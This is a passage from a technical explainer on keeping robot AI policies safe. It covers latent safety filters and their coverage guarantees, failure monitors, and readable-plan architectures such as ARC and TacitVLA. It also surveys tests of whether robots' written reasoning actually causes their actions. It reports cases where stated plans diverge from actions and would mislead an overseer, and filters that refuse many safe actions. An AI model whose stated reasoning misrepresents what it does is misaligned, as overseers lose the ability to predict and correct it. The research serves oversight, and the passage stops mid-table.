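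The cap *q_max* comes from calibration runs and keeps the search away from distant latents that may not correspond to anything physically possible. At the start of a run, when the filter has recorded few errors, it searches all the way out to *q_max*.

The coverage guarantee concerns a new run of *T* steps. With a probability of at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is no more than

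α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where α_traj is the share of steps that may exceed the cap. In one of their simulations, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is therefore 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17, or 47 percent of the steps, with a probability of at least 95 percent. That is a loose limit, and it applies to prediction errors rather than accidents.

The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. The filter can undermine this assumption by steering the robot into recovery movements that the calibration runs didn't contain. Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

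In the driving test, prediction error rose sharply when the car reached the slippery patch, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed the commands from 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions, with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the runs that would have failed. When the recorded commands jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, while ACoFi and the original latent filter mostly failed to. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others.

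UNISafe was safer than Cao and Bansal's filter in one simulation, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, but it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and the arm often stalled. Their filter completed more tasks, but it also left some unfinished because the policy hadn't learned to resume after an interruption.

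A filter that searches every latent within a fixed distance can refuse too many actions, because two latents can be close together even when the robot cannot get from one to the other in a single step. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) consider only next latents that are reasonably likely under the world model and resemble its training data, and they train the filter against the worst of these. On a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. The approach suits variation in the recordings, such as a spatula that is sometimes oily. It would probably not have helped with the slippery patch, since none of the recorded drives included one.

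### Safe and unsafe scenes with the same latent

An encoder discards most of the detail in an image, so it can map two different scenes to the same latent. If a push is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, a filter whose only inputs are the latent and the action will give the same output for both scenes and be wrong in one of them.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that this can happen even when the world model makes no errors. Their example has two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the encoder keeps only *x*₁. In a simple version, safety is 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₁ stays at 0, and *x*₂ equals its starting value times eᵗ. If *x*₂ starts at 0, it stays there and the system remains safe. If it starts at 0.01, safety falls from 0.99 to about −219 by *t* = 10. The latent is 0 throughout in both cases, so the world model predicts it perfectly and Cao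 and Bansal's filter would have no error to react to.

This example is deliberately extreme. The hidden quantity leaves no trace in the latent, grows without limit and reduces safety without limit. If it decayed on its own, or if the harm levelled off, the filter could compensate with a fixed safety margin.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) works out how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because of such merging. Two recorded latents are almost never exactly equal, so the paper groups similar latents and similar actions into *cells* and considers filters that make one decision per cell.

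Suppose a robot has recorded four pushes in the same cell, three safe and one that knocked over a glass. The filter must accept or refuse all four together, so blocking the unsafe push also blocks the three safe ones. If the robot has also recorded seven safe pushes in cells with no unsafe ones, any such filter that accepts no recorded unsafe push must refuse at least three of the ten safe pushes. Mootz and colleagues call this share, 30 percent here, the *overlap*.

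A trained classifier doesn't have to decide cell by cell, so it may be able to separate the four pushes if their latents differ a little. It can't separate them if the latents and actions are identical. A second encoder might help, but only if the camera image contains the missing information.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal and the camera images show a randomly placed block. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The first filter used the planner's own latent, which came from a world model trained without safety labels. The second used the latent of a world model whose training included the labels. The third used a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The researchers used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

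| Latent that the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions caused by the block that it accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the goals, but 37 percent of its runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate encoder, those figures fell to 6 and 1 percent.

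The planner's encoder received images of the block but left it out of the latent. To confirm this, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86 percent of the pairs.

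The filter on the planner's latent met its 2 percent target overall but accepted 15 percent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Conformal calibration limits the average over all hazards, and most hazards here involved walls, which this filter could avoid using the ball's position. An overseer who checked only the overall rate would miss the high error rate for the block.

The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The separate encoder was also a different type of network with a much smaller latent, so its advantage may not come entirely from how it used the labels.

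### Forecasting risk without video

ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, also uses a separate encoder trained to recognise failure. A detector turns the current image into a latent and gives it a risk score. A predictor then takes the latent and the proposed action chunk, estimates the latent after those actions without generating an image, and scores it with the same detector. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

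The training labels record only whether each run succeeded. In a successful run, the target risk is 0 at every step. In a failed run with *T* steps, it rises steadily, equalling *t*/(*T* − 1) at step *t*, so halfway through the run it is 0.5. Nobody has to mark when the failure began, but the steady rise is only a rough guess at how the danger developed.

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP in simulation with OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and a world-action model called Fast-WAM. Their main measure gives more credit for earlier alarms. A failure caught a quarter of the way through a run scores 0.75, and a missed failure scores 0. The measure gives equal weight to the average score over failures and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. ReAP scored between 0.65 and 0.78 in the four settings, and the best competing monitor in each scored between 0.58 and 0.76. On a real robot arm running π0.5, ReAP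 was the best monitor when the arm stacked plates or picked up cubes, but SAFE did slightly better when it folded cloth.

The forecasts themselves added little. With OpenVLA, the detector alone scored 0.671, the predictor alone scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.701. But the predictor does use the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues gave it action chunks from other runs of the same task, its score fell to 0.618.

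Forecasting adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 needs to choose a chunk of actions, so there is time to block the chunk before the arm moves. But in their real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms and let the arm continue, so they didn't find out whether stopping it would have prevented the failures.

### What counts as unsafe, and what to do about it

All these methods depend on someone deciding what counts as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues labelled images of spills, Mootz and colleagues used a simulator that recorded every contact with a wall or block, and ReAP learned from failed tasks. UNISafe can also block hazards that nobody labelled, but only if they look unfamiliar.

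Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, make the labelling easier. While the robot is in use, a person supplies a picture of the situation it should avoid, and the filter treats any latent similar enough to that picture as a failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the picture, so the developers don't need to retrain the filter for each new rule. In one test, the robot swept objects across a table and kept them out of whichever area the picture showed. A household could use a picture of the jar in the robot's gripper, but somebody would first have to realise that the jar was dangerous, and the filter would also stop the robot from carrying a jar of cold fat.

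A filter also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an action. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that stopping often isn't safe. Braking suddenly can spill a hot drink, dropping an object can hurt someone, and a robot that freezes mid-movement may lose its balance.

Mootz and colleagues build this requirement into their guarantee. They call a state *recoverable* if the fallback can avoid failure from there for a fixed number of steps and end somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. An action counts as unsafe if it leads to an unrecoverable state. Braking was a good fallback in the maze, where the ball came to rest without a later collision in all 2,500 runs they checked.

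Even with a good fallback, small risks add up over a run. About 17 percent of the recorded actions in the maze were unsafe. If a policy proposed unsafe actions at that rate and the filter accepted 2 percent of them, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one would get through in 60 actions, assuming independent errors. The 2 percent limit is based on random actions, and a policy's own actions may be harder to judge.

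Suppose the kitchen robot has a filter trained on spills and collisions. The robot lifts the jar of hot fat smoothly, so the safety value stays high and the filter doesn't intervene. If the developers had also labelled "jar in the gripper" as unsafe, the filter could block the grasp, provided its encoder gave jars and mugs different latents. If the filter intervened only as the robot approached the breakfast table, stopping would leave the robot holding hot fat close to people, and letting go would be worse. The fallback would have to carry the jar back and set it down on a clear part of the worktop, a manipulation task the robot could also get wrong.

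## Architectures that produce a plan before acting

The checks in the earlier sections leave the policy unchanged and try to predict what it will do. Developers can also build the agent so that it must turn the camera image into a plan before it issues motor commands, which lets an overseer inspect the plan before the arm moves. How much this helps depends on the plan's form, how often the agent updates it and how much it leaves to the component that moves the arm. One example is a robot that has to clear a table by putting a mug, a plate and a fork into a tub.

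### A planner that instructs a controller

In one design, a language model looks at the scene and writes a short instruction, such as "put the mug in the tub", and a second network, a VLA, turns it into movement. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its Gemini Robotics 1.5 system this way, with a planner that gives the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, can plan tasks that last several minutes.

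The Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 divided the work in the same way. According to 凤凰网, the humanoid had to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put each in the right container. The model that tracked the workflow presumably supplied the order, while the VLA had to work out how to grip a bracket in a loose heap. Google also tested the VLA on more than 200 real tasks, where its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task. A planner could assign one of these tasks, tying a bow on a gift box, in a single short instruction, so as controllers improve, the planner's text may cover less of what the robot does.

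*ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple planner built for comparison. (ARC is a method for training robots and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) GPT-5.5 looks at the first camera image and lists up to 12 subtasks, each a complete pick-and-place operation. About every two seconds, it checks whether the object has reached its destination and the gripper has let go. The robot moves to the next subtask after two positive checks in a row or when the current subtask runs out of time. It doesn't retry subtasks that time out, so an overseer could read "put the fork in the tub" while the mug from an earlier subtask is still on the table.

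Each subtask gets at least 15 seconds, and the controller outputs a new chunk every second. One sentence may therefore cover 15 or more chunks, and the overseer can't learn from it how those chunks differ.

### One model that writes and then acts

In *embodied chain of thought*, a single network writes the plan and then generates actions that depend on it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, fine-tuned π0 to do this with a three-part text. Halfway through clearing the table, it would look like this:

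- Plans: put the mug in the tub, put the plate in the tub, put the fork in the tub
- What has been done: put the mug in the tub
- Now I need to do: put the plate in the tub

The network chooses when to update the text. It outputs one marker to begin writing and a different one to begin moving. To get training data, Wu and colleagues had Gemini watch recorded demonstrations, split each into subtasks and note when each subtask ended, then checked the results by hand. Leaving out the previous plan, which the network also receives, training fits the two factors of

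p(plan, actions | image, instruction) = p(plan | image, instruction) × p(actions | plan, image, instruction)

Other versions write new text before every action chunk, which gives the overseer more to read but slows the robot down. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which such policies made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same network without the text.

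ARC's text is more detailed. Each *trace*, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues call it, describes the relevant state of the scene, why it matters, what could happen next, what the robot should change, its next action, what it should avoid and whether the task is complete.

### Points, paths and pictures

Plans can also take forms other than words, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe several from earlier research. Some systems mark points on the objects and specify where those points should end up, for example with the base of the mug above the tub, and an optimiser then computes a suitable movement. Others draw the intended path onto the camera image, which the controller already takes as input. A third group generates a picture of how the scene should look afterwards, as the second network did for π0.7 on the fridge task.

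The table below shows how each format might express the first step of clearing the table. The wording and coordinates are invented.

| Format | The plan | When it changes | Left to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's subtask | "Put the mug in the tub." | When the subtask is finished or out of time | Finding the mug, the path, the grip and the release |
| Embodied chain of thought | "Plans: mug, plate and fork into the tub. Done: nothing. Now: the mug." | Before every chunk, or when the network starts a new subtask | The same |
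| ARC trace | "The mug stands to the left of the plate, and the tub is empty. Lifting the mug by its handle will clear that side. Move the gripper to the handle without touching the plate. The table is not clear yet." | About once a second | The exact path and the force |
| Waypoints | Go to (0.42, −0.10, 0.12) metres, close the gripper, rise to 0.30, cross to (0.10, 0.45, 0.30), open it | Whenever an object moves | Movement between the points, and contact |
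| Marked path | A line on the camera image from the handle to the tub | Whenever an object moves | Depth, timing and grip |
| Goal image | A picture of the same table with the mug in the tub | Once per stage | How to get there |

A path or waypoint can expose a wrong target that isn't apparent from a sentence. If the kitchen robot should pick up the mug but is about to reach for the jar, its plan may still read "Pick up the mug", while a path ending at the jar would show the mistake. A goal image is less reliable here, because it can have the same bias toward success as a WAM's predicted video.

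### When a plan binds

A plan tells an overseer what the robot will do only if the controller depends on it. Write *z* for the plan, *o* for the current camera images and *a* for the action chunk. Most of these controllers receive both the plan and the images:

p(a | z, o)

This controller can ignore the plan whenever the images are enough to predict the action. The most that training can gain from the plan is

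gain = H(a | o) − H(a | z, o)

where H is again entropy, here the remaining uncertainty about the action. Suppose the people who recorded the demonstrations picked up the mug before the plate 95 percent of the time. A controller that ignores the plan is left with 0.29 bits of uncertainty about which object comes first. If the plan names the object, using it removes those 0.29 bits. If people had started with either object equally often, the gain would be 1 bit. And if they had always started with the mug, the gain would be zero, so training would give the controller no reason to use the plan. It could then reach for the mug even when the plan names the plate.

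The alternative is a controller that receives only the plan:

p(a | z)

A controller whose only input is the plan can't ignore it. However, "put the mug in the tub" doesn't specify where the mug is. Coordinates would get the gripper to the mug, but the controller still couldn't respond if the handle were a few millimetres off or the mug began to slip. A dropped mug falls 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, so a plan updated once a second would change too late.

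Adding enough detail to the plan to fully determine the robot's actions would make it unreadable. In ARC's version of π0.5, a one-second action chunk holds 15 commands of eight numbers each. A plan that specified all 120 numbers would just repeat the action chunk, and the robot still couldn't respond to a slip within that second.

One possible compromise is to give the controller only the plan and local information, such as joint positions, grip force and a close-up view from the wrist. It could then correct its grip but would have little chance to switch to another object across the table. The controllers in ARC and TacitVLA also receive the wider scene. A plan made of marked points and carried out by an optimiser comes closer to binding the robot's actions, because the optimiser has learned no behaviour from demonstrations. However, another network still has to put the points on the mug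 rather than the jar.

### How ARC gets the controller to use the text

Puthumanaillam and colleagues encountered this problem with π0.5. They fine-tuned it with two existing kinds of text, embodied chain of thought and plain subtasks, and found that the part that generates actions attended mostly to the images and little to the text. Attention doesn't prove what behaviour depends on, as they note, but the pattern is what we would expect if the text mostly repeated what the images showed.

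They responded by changing the text. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe existing robot recordings and pick out the important moments, and GPT-5.5 to write a trace for each one. This produced traces for about 1.2 million frames from 75,000 episodes without new robot data. The action generator gave these traces more attention, but π0.5's actions still changed little when a trace contradicted the demonstration.

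So they also replaced about 5 percent of the traces with ones that told the robot not to grasp the object that it grasped in the recording. Training then adds the penalty

(max{0, 0.3 − d})²

where *d* is the average difference between the action that π0.5 predicts from the false trace and the recorded action. At *d* = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, and from 0.3 upwards it is zero. The penalty pushes the action away from the recorded one but doesn't teach the robot what to do instead. All the false traces also begin with the same words, "Do not grasp the". The controller could therefore avoid much of the penalty by reacting to that phrase, without becoming sensitive to the rest of the text. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a WAM with a larger language component, already changed its actions when the text changed and gained nothing measurable from the penalty.

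While the robot runs, a separate language model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, writes the traces. In one recorded run, it wrote a new trace about every second while the robot carried out 15 commands a second. If a trace is late or has the wrong format, the policy keeps using the previous one, so the text can be out of date. The system checks only a trace's length and format, not whether it is true.

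The prompt tells the language model that a controller uses its paragraph and that "it is not read by a person", but an overseer can still read it. The language model stays fixed while the controller learns to use its text, so this training does not make the text drift from ordinary English.

### What ARC gained

The project page for *ARC* reports that π0.5's success rate on real-robot tasks rose from 9.5 to 91.7 percent with ARC. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran 28 tasks three times each, so these figures correspond to 8 and 77 successes in 84 attempts. The improvement is large, but they chose tasks that need reasoning, such as "Put the second tallest object in the bowl". The original π0.5 had to interpret this instruction by itself, while in the ARC version a large language model worked out which object was meant.

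The gains on RoboLab-120, a broader simulated benchmark, are probably a better guide to ordinary tasks:

| Policy and instructions | Original | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, vague | 15.2% | 45.1% |
| π0.5, default | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| π0.5, specific | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, default | 36.8% | 48.8% |

With ARC, π0.5 does equally well on vague and specific instructions, presumably because the language model fills in what the user left out. The trace also makes the action easier to generate. With one denoising step, the ARC version came within 0.4 percentage points of the original π0.5 with ten steps.

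A controller that follows its text more closely will also follow the text's mistakes. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a language model that treats an uncertain grasp as complete, then reasons from the wrong state. For an overseer, this is a fairly good kind of error because it appears in the text before the robot acts on it.

### Training on text without waiting for it

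ARC's results suggest that readable plans are worth producing. A more controlled experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained three versions of the same network. The first learned only to act. The second also learned to write reasoning, which it finished before each action. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasoning, but its action generator could not access the text for the current decision.

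| Test | No reasoning | Text before action | TacitVLA | Delay with text first | Delay with TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in altered scenes | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Simulated driving (scene score) | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 ms | 127 ms |
| Counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 220 ms | 127 ms |
| Pressing a button a set number of times | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 236–294 ms | about 170 ms |

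TacitVLA did about as well as the version that wrote out its reasoning before acting. Learning to write the reasoning had evidently improved the network's internal representation of the scene, which the action generator could use directly. Lu and colleagues point out that the network writes its text from inputs the action generator already has, so reading the text adds computation but no new information.

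This may explain why ARC's text was so useful. A much larger outside model wrote it, so it could contain conclusions that π0.5 would not have reached. Text seems to help most when its writer is more capable than the controller and the task needs that extra ability.

The three versions did not tie on every measure. In the driving test, the version that wrote first covered 1.01 kilometres per at-fault collision or departure from the road, compared with 0.87 for each of the other two. This is only weak evidence that reading the text made the driving safer, because each scene was run just three times and the version that wrote first had slightly more collisions in total.

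On the counting and button tasks, the text also serves as memory. A camera image of a button doesn't show how often the robot has pressed it, so the network keeps a written list of past subtasks. TacitVLA needs this list too, but it writes each entry while the arm is carrying out the chunk of actions that the entry describes. An overseer can still read the list, and later actions depend on it, but the newest entry comes too late for the overseer to block that chunk.

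### Reasoning in latents

Other developers drop the text and keep the intermediate reasoning as lists of numbers, called latents. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) presents a policy that reasons about both language and images in continuous latents and generates no written reasoning when it runs. In *Fast-ThinkAct*, Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) train a model to compress a teacher model's reasoning into latents, and report up to 89.3 percent less delay than policies that write out their reasoning.

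*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) offers a motive besides speed, arguing that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A sentence about the next subtask stays the same over many action chunks, so it gives little guidance about the movement needed now, and words are poor at expressing exact geometry. The paper's network instead produces a short series of vectors, called continuous thoughts, and uses them as context for the whole series of chunks that follows. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network also has to predict the right actions from the same vectors, which discourages vectors that only the original network can use.

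On a simulated benchmark with altered tasks and scenes, their method averaged 64.0 percent success and π0.5 averaged 58.0. The gains were larger when the researchers moved the objects (from 26.8 to 39.3 percent) or changed the goal (from 24.8 to 37.1 percent). A robot with a fixed habit goes wrong in those situations, so the method may make wrong-goal behaviour rarer but harder to read.

Wu and colleagues call their continuous thoughts shareable and verifiable, but they verify only that another copy of the network can act on them. To learn what the thoughts mean, a person would need probes or sparse autoencoders, and would face all the difficulties of reading goals from internal activity. Huang and colleagues describe Fast-ThinkAct's latents as verbalizable, meaning that one can turn them into words. This gives an overseer something to read, but an error in the translation could be hard to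 notice.

### Whether readable plans will last

Developers will probably keep readable plans as long as the performance gains outweigh the drawbacks. ARC is the best evidence that they currently do. An ordinary language model generates its text, and π0.5, without retraining, did about equally well with each language model the researchers tried, so a developer can switch to a better one when it comes out. General language models are improving quickly, and plain language is the interface they already share with VLAs. ARC also avoids most of the delay by generating text in the background, which adds only about 10 milliseconds to each pass of the control loop.

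A separate planner is also a convenient place to refuse dangerous requests. 凤凰网 reports that Google released a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. According to the report, Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The reported results don't cover the Gemini Robotics 2.5 VLA, but a company that relies on a language model to screen requests has a reason to keep using that model to direct the robot.

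The counterargument is that each of these benefits can be obtained another way. TacitVLA gets the benefit of reasoning during training and skips the text on tasks that don't need memory. Lu and colleagues mention other systems that store memories as latents. A company could also train a controller on a large model's reasoning until it no longer needed the large model, which is roughly what Fast-ThinkAct does. There is also pressure for speed. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that a robot's reasoning has to keep up with the physical world. In Lu and colleagues' household test, a new action was due every 250 milliseconds, and the text-first version needed about twice that long.

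Text will most likely survive for decisions that take seconds or minutes, such as which object to move next and whether the job is finished, and disappear from individual movements. Large language models are most useful for the slower decisions, where the delay also matters least. For individual movements, a developer could keep the text only for the overseer. Lu and colleagues suggest having TacitVLA write it while the arm moves, but they haven't tested this. In their driving test, writing the text took about 140 milliseconds per decision. In the household test it took about 350, longer than the 250 milliseconds between actions, so the network could write text for only every second action without slowing the robot down. TacitVLA's action generator doesn't receive the text, so the robot would make the same movement whatever TacitVLA wrote.

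## Whether the actions follow the stated plan

Suppose the table-clearing robot writes "put the mug in the tub" and then puts the mug in the tub. An overseer would like to conclude that the sentence explains the movement, and that the next sentence will explain the next one. That depends on which of these properties the plan has:

- Writing it improves the robot's performance.
- The robot's actions carry it out.
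- It helped cause those actions.

A plan can have any of these properties without the others. Learning to write plans improved TacitVLA's performance even though the newest text couldn't affect the movement. The robot may put the mug in the tub because every demonstration ended that way, whatever it wrote. A controller can also act on the sentence but pick up the plate by mistake, in which case the plan causes an action that doesn't carry it out.

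Researchers use *faithfulness* for more than one of these properties. Wu and colleagues, who trained π0 to write a three-part plan before it moves, use it when the actions achieve what the plan describes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use it when the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the action, and call reasoning that only helps performance *functional*. This section uses the causal meaning, because an overseer who wants to use the text to predict or correct the robot needs the text to affect what the robot does.

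### Good plans and wrong actions

Wu and colleagues trained a policy on ten long household tasks in simulation. It then wrote correct plans for those tasks 100 percent of the time but still failed 8 percent of its attempts, mostly because its actions didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese.

Their remedy, SEAL, checks actions against the plan before the robot executes them:

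1. The policy writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate action sequences for that subtask. Each continues until the policy is ready to write again, so it covers the whole subtask rather than a single chunk.
3. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the candidates as the policy generates them.
4. When a candidate finishes, GPT-4o receives the subtask, an image from the start of the episode and images of the predicted result. It decides whether the result fulfils the subtask.
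5. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

The table gives success rates for the policy that Wu and colleagues trained on their largest dataset:

| Test | Plan, no check | Plan with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 25% | 45% |
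| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

SEAL can only choose among the sequences that the policy generates. If each sequence has a 20 percent chance of carrying out the subtask, and the chances are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If each has a 1 percent chance, that falls to 10 percent. This probably explains why SEAL didn't help on new combinations when the policy had learned from the smallest dataset, where success was 16 percent with SEAL and 18 percent without it.

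The tests were also easier for SEAL than a real kitchen would be. Each copy of the simulator was exact, and once a candidate passed, the experiment continued from the state that candidate had reached. A real robot would have to rely on a learned world model, which has an optimism bias. GPT-4o took seven to ten seconds per answer, though its checks ran in the background and each covered many steps. It sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, especially when something blocked the view.

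Even so, this kind of check suits the jar of hot fat unusually well, because it can catch the mistake without anyone having listed jars as a hazard beforehand. If the plan is "pick up the mug" and the controller reaches for the usual spot beside the kettle, the predicted result shows a jar in the gripper, and the candidate action fails. All ten candidates might fail this way, which would be a good reason to stop the robot and call someone.

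SEAL also gives the plan some influence over a controller that doesn't otherwise follow it, because SEAL only lets through action sequences that match the text. But it checks the result against the plan, not against what the household wants. If the plan were "pick up the jar", SEAL would help the robot do that even if the household didn't want it to.

### Better driving without better reasoning

Most of the evidence on whether a plan causes the actions comes from driving models. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models write out their reasoning and then produce a *trajectory*, the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Foutter and colleagues compared two Alpamayo checkpoints on 200 samples, one trained to imitate annotated demonstrations and the other trained further with reinforcement learning.

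An annotator saw the camera image and the text from each checkpoint and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers also recorded which checkpoint's trajectory was closer to the expert driver's.

The further training improved the car's sideways position most reliably when it had also improved the reasoning. But trajectories often improved even when the reasoning was no better, including when neither checkpoint's text fitted the scene and when the annotator preferred the older checkpoint's text. When the two texts were similar, the car's forward position improved by about the same amount whether or not they fitted the scene.

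Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right because splitting 200 samples into so many categories leaves few in each. Better trajectories with unchanged text also don't prove that the controller ignores the text, since training could have taught it to carry out the same text more accurately. But the result does undermine the common assumption that a developer who rewards good driving will also get good explanations.

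### Five consistency checks

To measure the written reasoning itself, Foutter and colleagues trained a planner that writes three parts in a fixed order. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a manoeuvre (z₂) and names a decision such as "keep lane" (z₃). Then it outputs the trajectory *a*. Write *o* for the camera images and the car's own state. Five checks compare these parts in pairs:

| Pair | An example that fails |
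|---|---|
| Observation and description (o, z₁) | A fallen tree blocks the lane, and the text describes a clear road. |
| Description and justification (z₁, z₂) | The text describes the tree, then justifies driving on because the lane is clear. |
| Justification and decision (z₂, z₃) | The text justifies going round the tree, then names "keep lane". |
| Decision and trajectory (z₃, a) | The decision is "change lanes", and the car drives straight on. |
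| Justification and trajectory (z₂, a) | The text justifies slowing down before the lane change, and the car changes lanes at full speed. |

In the last example, the trajectory fits the decision "change lanes" and so passes the fourth check. The fifth catches the missing slowdown. Each check *R* gives 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the overall score is the product

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

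A single failure therefore makes the whole score 0.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the reasoning. On 100 pieces of reasoning, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the check. In about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a planner trained only by imitation passed all five checks 27.7 percent of the time, and its description matched the scene only 48.0 percent of the time.

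Further training that rewarded accurate trajectories, plus a correctly formatted text, cut the average trajectory error by about a third. The share of cases that passed all five checks rose to 43.4 percent, so the written reasoning did become more consistent. But most of that came from the two checks that involve the trajectory. The description of the scene barely improved, to 51.7 percent. (Foutter and colleagues also turned the checks into a training reward, with a critic called Pinocchio.)

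Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy must pass all five checks. Their strict definition of faithful allows each part to depend only on the part before it, so the trajectory depends only on the named decision. They also assume that each part makes sense given the one before.

Agreement between the text and the trajectory doesn't show that the text caused the trajectory, because the network can produce the same trajectory without using the text. Suppose a car approaches a red light. One pathway in the network turns the image into the text "the light is red, so stop", and a separate pathway turns the same image into a braking trajectory. Both pathways learned from drivers who stop at red lights, so the text and the trajectory agree in all five pairs. The car would still brake if someone deleted the text.

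Even the claim that passing is necessary applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A controller that acts on "change lanes" but steers badly fails the fourth check, even though the text caused the steering. Nearly all controllers receive the camera images as well as the plan, so they don't meet the strict definition. For these controllers, it is more useful to ask how much the plan can change the action.

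### Edited images

The direct test is to change the plan and keep everything else the same. If the planner wrote "keep lane", an experimenter replaces it with "turn right" and generates a new trajectory from the same images. A car that follows its text now turns right. If the trajectory came from the images alone, the car stays in its lane. In the notation of causal inference, the experimenter measures

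p(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o)

where *do* means that someone set the decision from outside instead of letting the planner write it.

Foutter and colleagues consider this test too impractical to optimise a policy for directly. To see how their finished planner handles rare dangers, they edited the images instead. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint in a hazard, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. Each hazard should have changed both the reasoning and the trajectory. The table gives the number of scenes in which they did, worked out from the published percentages (which fit 65 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5):

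| Planner | Text responded | Trajectory responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the Pinocchio critic | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained to reason like the expert annotations | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained for accurate trajectories | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper describes the top result as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo, a difference of two scenes. The low numbers matter more than this difference. The planner trained with the critic responded to the hazard with its trajectory in 21 scenes, and its text matched in five of those. If the text and trajectory were independent, about four matches would be expected by chance.

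When a cyclist was painted into the scene, the planner trained for accurate trajectories wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. An overseer who read only the text would have approved both actions.

Editing the image is still a weaker test than overwriting the plan. The text and the trajectory both depend on the image, so they can change together even if neither affects the other. In most of these scenes they did not change together, which is fairly good evidence that the text does not explain the trajectory. But none of the planners had trained on generated images, so they may do better on ordinary roads.

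### Overwriting the plan

Several groups have changed or removed the reasoning text, with conflicting results. The most careful experiment is in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten actions, on ten simulated tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, so the images alone can't determine which task the robot should do.

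They replaced every object name in a text with another, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They did this to the instruction, to the robot's plan or to both, and ran 600 episodes of each combination. Success always means completing the original task:

| Instruction | Plan | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
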